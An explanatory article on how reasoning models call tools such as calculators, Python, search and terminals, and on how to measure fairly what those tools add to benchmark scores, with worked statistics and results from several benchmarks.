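# Tool use by reasoning models: what calculators, search and terminals add to benchmark scores

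## What happens when a reasoning model uses a tool?

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working, which developers call its thinking, before it answers. The thinking can take a few lines or tens of thousands of tokens, and many models have a reasoning-effort setting that makes it longer or shorter.

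A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call during a task, such as a calculator, a search engine, a code interpreter, a terminal or an image cropper. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often go up when a model can use tools, so developers publish many results both with and without them. The difference between the two scores is the tool gain. The meaning of this gain depends on what the tool did.

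### One multiplication without a tool

Take 48,317 × 90,264. With no tools, a reasoning model does roughly what a person does with a pencil, and splits the second number up:

- 48,317 × 90,000 = 4,348,530,000
- 48,317 × 200 = 9,663,400
- 48,317 × 60 = 2,899,020
- 48,317 × 4 = 193,268

The four lines add up to 4,361,285,688. The model generated each digit without a calculator, the same way it generates the next word of a sentence, and one mistake is enough to spoil the result. If the third line comes out as 2,889,020, the total becomes 4,361,275,688, which is wrong even though it has the right number of digits and is about the right size.

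Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, had small models answer multiplication problems immediately, in at most ten tokens, which left no room for working. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% of 16,991 problems right, though about half the problems were only two digits by two. Its wrong answers were off by just 1.1% on average. On problems of three digits by three, it was right 26.5% of the time. Earlier evaluations, reviewed in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), also found that accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer and require more carries.

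Writing out the working fixes much of this, but it can take thousands of tokens. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight leading models of 2025 calculations on numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator or Python. With minimal thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2% of the products exactly right and used 21 tokens on each. With maximal thinking, it got 97.8% right but used about 8,750 tokens per product, for a multiplication that a pocket calculator does instantly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used nearly 12,000 tokens per product and got only 42.2% right. Kreitner and colleagues treat these scores as upper bounds because they could not see inside the commercial models to rule out hidden tool use. All of these models are now out of date.

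### The same multiplication with Python

Now offer the model a Python interpreter. Between the two sits a harness, the software around the model that offers it tools, runs its calls and sets its limits. Before the model sees the question, the harness puts a description of each tool into its text. For the terminal tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that description consists of a name, a line on what the tool does, and fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows. The model gets only this description, never the tool's own code. Then the loop starts:

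1. The model reads the question and thinks. It might write that a five-digit product is quicker and safer in Python.
2. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its input, here `print(48317 * 90264)`. Then it stops generating.
3. The harness runs the code and gets back `4361285688`.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the text so far and hands the whole thing back to the model.
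5. The model thinks again with the result in front of it. It might check that 48,000 × 90,000 is about 4.3 billion. It then answers, or writes another call, and the loop goes round again.

The model only writes text, and other software acts on some of it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, write the loop as two lines:

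$$s_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c_{i-1}), \qquad c_i \leftarrow c_{i-1} \oplus s_i \oplus R(s_i)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c_{i-1}$ is all the working so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which generates the next step $s_i$ from both. $R(s_i)$ is the result the harness returned after running the code in that step, and $\oplus$ means "append". In the example, $s_1$ is the first bit of thinking plus the Python call, and $R(s_1)$ is the number 4361285688. Only $R$ comes from outside the model, so anything a tool contributes to a score has to come through that term.

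Exact arithmetic does not guarantee a correct answer. If the model types 48,371 instead of 48,317, Python will correctly multiply the wrong number. Kreitner and colleagues object to calculators in general because the model must still spot each operation, set it up correctly and wait for the result. They call both tools and long written working "crutches", and would rather build models that can do arithmetic internally.

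Some tool calls also fail, for example because the code has a typo or the search engine has received too many requests. The harness then returns an error message instead of a result, and the model reads the message. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the company's model, Claude, will retry two or three times with corrections before giving up.

Longer tasks can require several tool calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks how much revenue 150 units at $50 each bring in, and how that compares with the average month. The model gets 7500 from a calculator, then 5200 from a database, and answers that the revenue is 44% above average. It can think only once, before the first call, or it can think again after each result, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking and which lets the model change course if a number looks odd. Anthropic's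 *Steering thinking* explains that the effort setting guides how often and how deeply Claude does this. Tools may therefore give a model more chances to think as well as more information.

The text keeps growing because each pass includes everything that came before it. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in response to a single request and run out of context window, the most text that a model can handle at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a process called compaction. Some harnesses also cap the number of rounds. The same model with the same tools can therefore get different results in different harnesses.

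A score reported "with tools" usually means that tools were available to the model, which may have answered some questions without them. Harnesses normally let the model decide whether to call a tool. Some models can be forced to call one, but Anthropic's documentation warns that the model then skips its thinking, and Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject such requests with an error.

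### What each kind of tool supplies

A calculator supplies only exact arithmetic, while a code interpreter can also repeat an operation a million times. To find which pairs of five-digit numbers multiply to 4,361,285,688, a short program can try all 90,000 candidates in a moment, whereas a model working in prose could answer only by finding a more efficient method. A program can also estimate the odds in a complicated dice game by simulating it a hundred thousand times and counting the outcomes.

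Web search supplies facts, especially those newer than the model's training or too obscure for it to have retained. Harnesses often split the job between two tools, one that returns a list of results and one that fetches a page. Search doesn't replace a calculator, and many tasks need both. OpenAI's (2025) announcement of o3 and o4-mini gives the example of a user who asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for utility data, write Python to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result.

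A terminal gives a model access to files and programs. The model writes a command, such as one that prints the contents of a file, and reads the output. Because a terminal can run Python, a model with a terminal usually has a calculator and a code interpreter too. If the machine is online, the model may also be able to reach the web. Harnesses commonly confine the model's commands to a container, an isolated computing environment, or at least limit which folders the model can change.

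An image cropper returns a picture, which gives the model a closer look at part of the original. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes models that crop, zoom into and rotate a user's image while they think. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, o3 has to read the handwriting in a photo of a notebook. It zooms in, finds the text upside down, rotates the image, crops the relevant part, and reads a reminder to finish a roadmap by 4 February. The crop puts that part in a form the model can read, but adds no information that wasn't in the photo.

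Some tools also change things. A model can describe an email in plain text, but it takes a tool to send one.

### From prompting to training

Language models called tools before reasoning models existed. In Program of Thoughts, a 2023 method and the earliest of the forms that Zhao and colleagues compare, a prompt tells the model to write one Python program, and the program's output becomes the answer without the model reviewing it. Developers then built function calling into their models, so that a model could make a call, read the result and call again. They first trained models to do this by imitating worked examples, and later used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also train reasoning models this way, so the two lines of work could merge, and in 2025 they did, with models calling tools while thinking.

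The usual landmark is the release of o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools. Their system card, a safety report published the same day, describes models that search the web, run Python and crop images while reasoning (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that users did not have to prompt them to do so. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini, AI models that think with images* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that o3 made some 600 tool calls in a row on one hard problem.

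OpenAI's deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, had launched ten weeks before them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of the still unreleased o3 and was trained on browser and Python tasks using the methods behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. The April releases brought the same ability to general-purpose models.

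According to an early copy of Anthropic's developer notebook, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) thought before it requested a tool but not again after it received the result. The current version of the notebook, Albert's *Extended Thinking with Tool Use* (2025), covers Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may think before the first call and between calls. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT.

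### Tests where tools are optional, and tests that need them

The multiplication can be done with or without a tool, so a model can be tested both ways and the scores compared. But a model that cannot see the screen or press a key cannot edit the spreadsheet, however well it reasons, so its score without tools would always be zero. A tool gain is meaningful only on tests that a model can attempt without tools.

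Zhao and colleagues designed every task in their benchmark, ReasonZoo, so that a model can solve it by reasoning in words alone or with outside help. Its nine categories range from Sudoku and Boolean logic to production planning and school physics. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) has mathematics and general-knowledge questions that work with or without tools, but it also has a customer-service task that requires them. In that task, the model plays a shop's agent for up to ten turns and can use tools to look up products, stock, policies, orders and prices. The state of a made-up customer's order is only in the shop's records, so a run without tools would not provide a sensible comparison.

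Some tests, such as GAIA, fall in between. GAIA is a set of real-world questions that, according to OpenAI, require web browsing and skill with tools. A model without a browser could still guess, but its score would mostly measure luck and memory.

A test can also allow tools that its questions hardly require. Li and colleagues found that even a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve a substantial share of several popular question sets without tools, which leaves little room for tools to improve the score. They used that model to select the hardest questions, keeping 500 of the 7,405 in HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining several facts. Tools have more room to raise scores on the selected questions, but these were chosen because a model without tools did badly on them, so the gain on the full set could be much smaller.

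Even when a model can be tested both with and without tools, the two scores may not be comparable. With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI cautioned against comparing that score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier.

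## How is the gain from tools measured?

The fairest way to find out what tools add is to run one model twice on the same questions and change only whether it has tools. This takes six steps:

1. Choose a model version, a set of questions and a reasoning-effort setting, and keep all three fixed.
2. Run the model with tools withheld. This is the no-tools condition.
3. Run the model with tools offered, and list them. This is the with-tools condition.
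4. Give both conditions the same token budget, the most text that the model may read and write on one question, and publish it.
5. Repeat each condition several times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries.
6. Mark every answer with the same grader, and keep the result for each question as well as the total. The grader is often another language model, which compares the answer with a reference answer.

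Li and colleagues ran matched pairs of this kind on the mathematics and general-knowledge questions in TIDE-Bench. In July 2026, Anthropic ran a similar comparison with its model Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Both runs had a cap of one million tokens and the same grader, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 5 scored 56.3% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and code execution.

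### What each choice changes

Because the model usually decides whether to call a tool, the difference between its scores with and without tools measures the effect of making them available. Suppose that tools raise a score by 8 points and that the model called one on 40% of the questions. If having tools available made no difference on the other 60%, the gain on the questions with calls was 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20 points. Forcing a call on every question would measure a different effect, because it would include cases where a tool is useless or distracting. A tester also can't just compare the questions with calls to the rest, since the model may call tools mostly on the harder ones.

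A model can call a tool without using it to get the answer, so Li and colleagues check whether the final answer appears in what the tools returned, by looking for overlapping words or an equal number. A correct answer that fails this check may have come from the model's memory.

The runs with and without tools have to use the same reasoning effort, because thinking alone can raise a score greatly, as it did for GPT-5's multiplications. A calculator would seem to help a lot if the baseline were that model's score with minimal thinking, but hardly at all if it were the score with maximal thinking.

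The token budget matters for a similar reason. Tools give a model more to read and more chances to think, so part of its gain could come from doing more work. Li and colleagues found that tools reduced token use on two sets of mathematics problems, where short programs replaced long written working, but greatly increased it on HotpotQA. One solution is to give the model the same token limit with and without tools. Another is to compare the two conditions at equal cost. Anthropic did this for Opus 5 on a chart-reading test and found that thinking with tools gave significantly higher scores than thinking alone at the same or lower cost.

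Repeated runs show how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Scores still varied when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the overall error. He recommends averaging several attempts at each question. In his example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four attempts per question halve the variance of the score. Extra attempts can reduce the variance by at most two thirds in total, because the rest comes from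 which questions are on the test.

Small tests need the most repeats. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a set of 40 hard physics problems five times and a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam once, according to its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

A tester who runs each question several times can report the average score or count only the questions that the model gets right every time. The two measures can show very different gains from the same tool. Suppose a calculator raises a model's chance of getting a certain kind of problem right from 60% to 95%. The average rises by 35 points, while the chance of five correct answers in a row rises by nearly 70 points, from about 8% (0.6⁵) to about 77% (0.95⁵). If the tool instead raises the chance from 10% to 45%, the average also rises by 35 points, but the chance of five in a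 row reaches only about 2%. Testers usually report the average, but someone who plans to rely on a model without checking its work would care more about whether it succeeds every time.

### Three measures of the difference

Let $p_0$ be the score without tools and $p_1$ the score with tools, both as fractions, on a test of $n$ questions. The tool gain in percentage points is

$$G = 100\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

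The share of remaining errors removed is

$$E = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

If $f$ is the number of answers fixed (wrong without tools, right with them) and $b$ the number broken (right without tools, wrong with them), the net gain is

$$G = 100\,\frac{f - b}{n}.$$

The tool gain in points is the easiest measure to read, but the starting score limits it. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. The share of errors removed adjusts for this. On Chartography, the chart-reading test, Opus 5 rose from 29.6% to 83.0% with tools, gaining 53.4 points and removing 76% of its errors. A rise from 73.9% to 77.3% adds 3.4 points and removes 13% of errors. The chart result is almost sixteen times as large in points but only about six times as large in share of errors removed.

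The two measures can also rank tests differently. Anthropic reports that tools raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, from 49.8% to 57.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 77.5% to 84.8% on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents. The gain in points was larger on the exam (8.1 against 7.3), but tools removed only 16% of the errors there, compared with 32% on GDP.pdf, where an "error" is a grading condition that the answer failed to meet.

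The share of errors removed can understate a gain, because faulty questions often make it impossible for a model to remove all of its errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If 30% of a test's questions have no answer that the grader would accept, a model whose score rises from 60% to 65% has removed an eighth of its errors, but half of those it could have removed.

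The measure also becomes unstable when few errors remain. Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them on 49 research-level mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. The difference is one more correct answer out of 196, yet it removes 6% of the errors. If tools lower a score from 95% to 90%, the formula gives minus 100%, which exaggerates a five-point drop.

Splitting the net gain into answers fixed and answers broken is the most informative of the three, because many answers can change even when the net gain is small. A tool that fixes 30 answers and breaks 25 has the same net gain as one that fixes 5 and breaks none, but it needs a different remedy. The first tool clearly helps on some questions, and the model might do much better if it used the tool more selectively. Calculating the split requires the result for every question, which developers rarely publish.

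### A worked example

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with search, page fetching and code execution. The gain from tools is 7.9 points, which is an 18% reduction in errors.

Chance could have made that gain larger or smaller. The standard error gives the typical size of such chance variation. If the two runs are treated as independent, as though each had its own 2,500 questions, Miller's formula gives

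$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.568 \times 0.432}{2500} + \frac{0.647 \times 0.353}{2500}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 5.2 to 10.6 points.

This calculation wastes information. Both runs used the same questions, and a question that is hard without tools will often be hard with them too. A paired calculation looks at the change on each question, which removes the difficulty that the two runs share. Anthropic gives only the totals, so the counts here are invented. Suppose tools fixed 325 answers and broke 127, while 1,293 stayed right and 755 stayed wrong. The net gain is 198 answers, or 7.9 points, and the standard error is

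$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{f + b - \frac{(f-b)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{2500}\sqrt{452 - \frac{198^2}{2500}} \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8 points. The interval narrows to between 6.3 and 9.6 points.

Other counts would produce the same gain with a different standard error:

| Answers fixed | Answers broken | Tool gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
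| 325 | 127 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 414 | 216 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| 699 | 501 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

The independent calculation assumes the bottom row, in which tools changed the result on almost half the questions, mostly at random. That seems unlikely for one model tested twice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of a single score. For this exam that would be 1.0 points, as in the third row. Wang compared different models, though, and two runs of the same model may give matching results more often.

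Tools may not have caused all 127 broken answers, because two no-tools runs of the same model would also differ on some questions. If they differed on 250, with 125 answers changing from right to wrong and 125 from wrong to right, then chance alone would produce about as many broken answers. A tester needs at least one extra no-tools run to separate the effect of tools from chance.

Wang found that this randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, so pairing works best with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models' scores need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

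Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's scores over five runs, so the standard errors should be somewhat smaller than these single-run figures. But five runs of 2,500 questions give a less precise score than 12,500 different questions would, because five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Miller describes the same problem in tests where several questions share a passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Tests that ask several questions about one picture also have this problem.

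### Different questions, budgets and graders

The margin of error accounts only for chance. A gain can be far larger than that margin and still be a wrong measure of the tools' effect, because something else changed between the two runs.

Sometimes the scores with and without tools come from different sets of questions. Humanity's Last Exam includes 342 questions with images, and some developers report scores only on the 2,158 questions without them. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists the two kinds of score separately. Grok 4 Heavy, a 2025 system from xAI, scored 44.4% on the full set and 50.7% on the text-only set. Anyone who compared a no-tools score on the full set with a with-tools score on the text-only set could credit tools with about 6 points that came from leaving out the image questions. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the difference between the two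 sets was only 1.5 points, so the same correction won't work for every model.

Questions can also drop out for technical reasons. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a with-tools run loses questions like this, the no-tools score should exclude the same ones.

Runs with and without tools often have unequal token budgets, as in the Mythos Preview example. Anthropic let the with-tools run continue for up to three million tokens by compacting earlier work, while its standard set-up allowed a context window of at most one million. Some of the 7.9-point gain may come from the longer run. But Opus 5 gained 8.4 points with both conditions capped at one million tokens and no compaction, so a gain of about this size doesn't require a larger budget, at least for a similar model.

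A model grader can bias the comparison between runs with and without tools, even when it grades both. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, its earlier grader for image tests, occasionally failed to format its verdict properly, particularly after long records of tool use. This lowered scores on two tests of reading scientific figures. Since only runs with tools produce such records, the fault would have made tools look less useful than they were. Anthropic switched to a newer grader and retested its earlier models.

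Changing graders between runs can distort the measured gain from tools. On DRACO, a test of research reports, the choice of grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems, according to Anthropic. If one grader marked the no-tools reports and another marked the with-tools reports, the difference between graders could be larger than most tool gains.

The required answer format can also affect scores. In earlier DRACO runs, Anthropic asked models to put their report between two markers. At high reasoning effort, the models occasionally left the markers out, so the harness scored complete reports as empty. Anthropic now has the model write its report to a file.

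### Bugs, time limits and computing power

Most technical failures lower only the score with tools, which makes the measured gain from tools too small. A model that answers without tools needs little more than a connection and enough time, while a model with a terminal also needs a working container, enough memory and tools that work as described.

A model's score can change when its tools and settings do. Anthropic first reported that Mythos Preview scored 79.6% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Two months later, Anthropic reported 85.4% for the same model after fixing a bug in the zoom tool and letting the model write more in each turn.

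Bugs can lower no-tools scores too. Anthropic's harness for GDP.pdf unnecessarily truncated documents longer than 100 pages, and scores rose significantly after Anthropic fixed the bug. If a similar bug removes pages from the model's prompt but leaves the complete file in its container, the measured gain from tools will partly reflect access to the missing pages.

Computing resources also affect benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out in a terminal, under six different allowances of memory and processing power, with the same model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest allowance, which shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task.

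Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly stopped containers from crashing. Crashes and similar failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely moved because most of the runs saved from crashing produced wrong answers anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while these failures fell by only 1.6, so the model was solving tasks that it could not have solved with fewer resources. In one task that required fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages. With little memory, the container crashed during the installation, before the model had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

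On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power, five times the memory raised scores by just 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of differences below 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are documented and match.

Time limits can matter even more. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard limits, and 92.1% when Anthropic extended the limits to four hours and corrected some faulty tasks. The same changes raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 68.3% to 75.3%. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra time. A model can also score higher on a faster server because it completes more steps within the time limit.

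### Refusals and fallback models

Some models now come with safety filters that block questions about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The filter may produce a refusal or pass the question to a weaker model, known as a fallback. Either way, the score no longer measures only the model named in the results.

Testers had to decide how to count refusals by Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards for public use. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, it refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam when Artificial Analysis tested it. Artificial Analysis included answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and reported a combined score of 53%. Another testing company, Vals AI, published two results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback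 answers, which ranked second among the models tested, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which ranked 94th.

Both methods are valid. Counting refusals as failures measures what a user without a fallback would get, while including the fallback measures what a user with one would get. A tester who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do could leave out the refused questions, but would need to do so in both conditions. The remaining questions would cover less biology and cybersecurity than the original test.

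Filters can change the gain from tools as well as the scores. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying model, but their gains on Humanity's Last Exam differ. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 went from 59.0% without tools to 64.5% with them, a gain of 5.5 points. Fable 5 went from 56.5% to 63.9%, a gain of 7.4 points, according to the Opus 5 system card. Chance may explain some of the difference, and the larger gain is not evidence that Fable 5 uses tools better.

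Long tool runs may also give a filter more chances to block a request, because the harness sends the model a new request after every tool result. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered a refusal, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task in those runs. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Suppose a filter refused 9% of questions without tools and 15% with them, and the model would have answered 60% of the additional refused questions correctly. Counting refusals as failures would then lower the measured gain from tools by 3.6 points.

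Anthropic reports Claude Fable 5.2's results with the safeguards on, and adds the score of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, where the safeguards make a difference. On a set of scientific tasks in a terminal, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so the safeguards lower the score by 0.7 percentage points. The same table doesn't show how much tools add on Humanity's Last Exam or Chartography, because it gives Fable 5.2's score on the first only with tools (74.2%) and on the second only without them (73.4%).

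## What do calculators, code and terminals add on text problems?

Python can add anywhere from nothing to more than 50 points to a model's score on a text test. The clearest evidence comes from self-contained questions, where a tool can contribute only computation. On these questions a terminal is mostly another way to run Python, so experimenters usually offer a calculator, a Python interpreter or both.

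*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models under five conditions: no tools, a calculator, Python, web search, and all three tools together. The calculator could do basic arithmetic, square roots and powers. Python had only its standard library, and web search returned the top five results.

Their test has 44 kinds of task. The 29 easy ones include multiplying numbers and sorting lists, the five medium ones are about number sequences, and the ten hard ones are mostly puzzles such as Sudoku. A program generates the problems from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities per task, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a given problem in training. Another program checks the answers and accepts any valid solution.

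Srivastava and colleagues published scores under all five conditions for five of the models. Averaged over the easy, medium and hard tasks, they are (in %):

| Model | No tools | Calculator | Python | Search | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 72.9 | 79.8 | 67.1 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 69.8 | 77.3 | 66.1 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 38.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 53.4 | 62.5 |
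| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.1 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 76.2 | 83.2 |

Python added 5 to 20 points to every model's score, and the calculator added 1 to 6. Search added less than half a point, as expected, since the problems are new and nobody has posted the answers.

The last column probably overstates how much tools help. Python can do everything the calculator can, and search didn't help, so all three together should barely beat Python alone, yet GPT-5-nano gained another 24 points. Its all-tools scores almost match its scores on the main leaderboard, where the GPT-5 models ran at maximum reasoning effort. In a separate test, Srivastava and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised GPT-5-nano's score on the easy tasks from 52% to 96%, the same as its all-tools score on those tasks. Much of the 24-point gain may therefore come from longer reasoning. One of the headline results, that GPT-5-nano's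 score falls by 44 points without tools, is uncertain for the same reason.

### Long sums and long searches

The results for single tasks are more informative than the averages. These are GPT-5's scores (in %):

| Task | No tools | Calculator | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 82.4 | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric sequence | 54.2 | 78.4 | 76.8 |
| Algebraic sequence | 52.8 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
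| Fibonacci sequence | 58.4 | 72.6 | 84.2 |
| Cryptarithmetic | 45.6 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| N-queens | 28.1 | 28.4 | 72.3 |
| Sudoku | 12.3 | 12.8 | 67.2 |

In a geometric sequence, each number is the previous one times a fixed ratio. Once the model has spotted the ratio, only large multiplications remain. A calculator does those as well as Python does, and it added 24 points. Solving a Sudoku means trying a digit, following the consequences and going back when they lead to a contradiction, which a short program can do thousands of times. Python added 55 points there, while a calculator added half a point because Sudoku involves no arithmetic. Cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, falls in between because it needs both arithmetic and search.

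It is unclear whether Python raised GPT-5's average score on the hard puzzles by 17 points or 30. Its no-tools scores on the ten hard tasks average 38%, but Srivastava and colleagues report 50% for the hard tasks as a whole. With Python, both averages are about 67%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the contrast between a calculator and Python on Sudoku.

An example from Srivastava and colleagues shows why a written search is fragile. The task is to place ten queens on a ten-by-ten board so that none attacks another. GPT-5 goes row by row, placing queens in columns 1, 3, 5, 2, 8, 10, 4, 6, 9 and 7. It then writes that it has checked all 45 pairs and found no conflicts, and Srivastava and colleagues present the answer as correct. But the queens in rows 4 and 8 are four rows and four columns apart, so they attack each other diagonally, as do those in rows 1 and 9 and those in rows 7 and 10. A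 program that compared every pair would have found all three conflicts.

A textbook program solves ordinary Sudokus almost instantly, but GPT-5 with Python failed on a third of them. In those cases, the model must have written a faulty program, miscopied the grid or misreported the answer.

### From constraints to a program

The models in BeyondBench are now old. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them from early 2026, on 329 problems that require this kind of search. In each problem, the model must find an object that meets a list of conditions or answer that none exists. A checker tests only the object, which mathematicians call a witness, and not the model's explanation.

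A model with tools could run Python over up to eight rounds. The Python installation included general-purpose solvers, which take a list of logical conditions and either find values that satisfy them or prove that none exist. The model had no internet access and could not open the benchmark's own checker.

In one of the problems, the model has to put ten marks on a ten-by-ten grid, with one in each row and each column. Every pair of marks defines an arrow from the left one to the right one, and no two of the 45 arrows may have the same length and direction. Such a pattern is called a Costas array. There are 3,628,800 ways to place one mark in each row and column, and few of them qualify. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved the problem as follows:

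1. It remembered two patterns that it thought might work and had Python test them. Neither is a Costas array.
2. In the same program, it turned the conditions into a search. The program places marks one column at a time. Before it accepts a mark, it computes the arrows from all the earlier marks and rejects the position if any arrow has already appeared. When no row works, it goes back a column and tries something else.
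3. The search found a pattern whose marks, from left to right, are in rows 0, 1, 3, 7, 4, 9, 8, 6, 2 and 5. The whole call took 35 milliseconds.
4. The model wrote a second program that recalculated all 45 arrows and looked for repeats.
5. It submitted the pattern, and the checker accepted it.

A reader can check the witness by hand. From each column to the next, the mark moves by 1, 2, 4, −3, 5, −1, −2, −4 and 3 rows, without repeats. Between columns two apart, it moves by 3, 6, 1, 2, 4, −3, −6 and −1, again without repeats. The same is true at every longer distance.

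The model itself translated the English conditions into code and checked the result. It didn't use a ready-made solver, and many models usually don't. Pati and colleagues found that 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's Python calls were plain loops that try possibilities, while xAI's Grok 4.20 used a solver called Z3 in 44% of its calls.

Some of the problems can be solved with a trick instead of a search. DeepSeek V4 Flash, this time without tools, had to arrange the numbers 0 to 10 so that the gaps between neighbours are 1 to 10 in some order. It alternated the smallest and largest numbers left, which gave 0, 10, 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5, with gaps of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. A Python search could also have found this arrangement.

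### How Python changed the ranking

These are the scores that Pati and colleagues report on all 329 problems:

| Model | No tools (%) | Python (%) | Tool gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 47.4 | 66.3 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | 1.8 |
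| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | −3.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 | 59.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0 | 36.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 62.3 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 31.9 | 23.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked eleventh of the twelve models without tools and fourth with them. Opus 4.7 rose from fifth to second, and Grok 4.20 fell from second to fifth. Someone choosing a model for this kind of work by its no-tools score could easily pick the wrong one.

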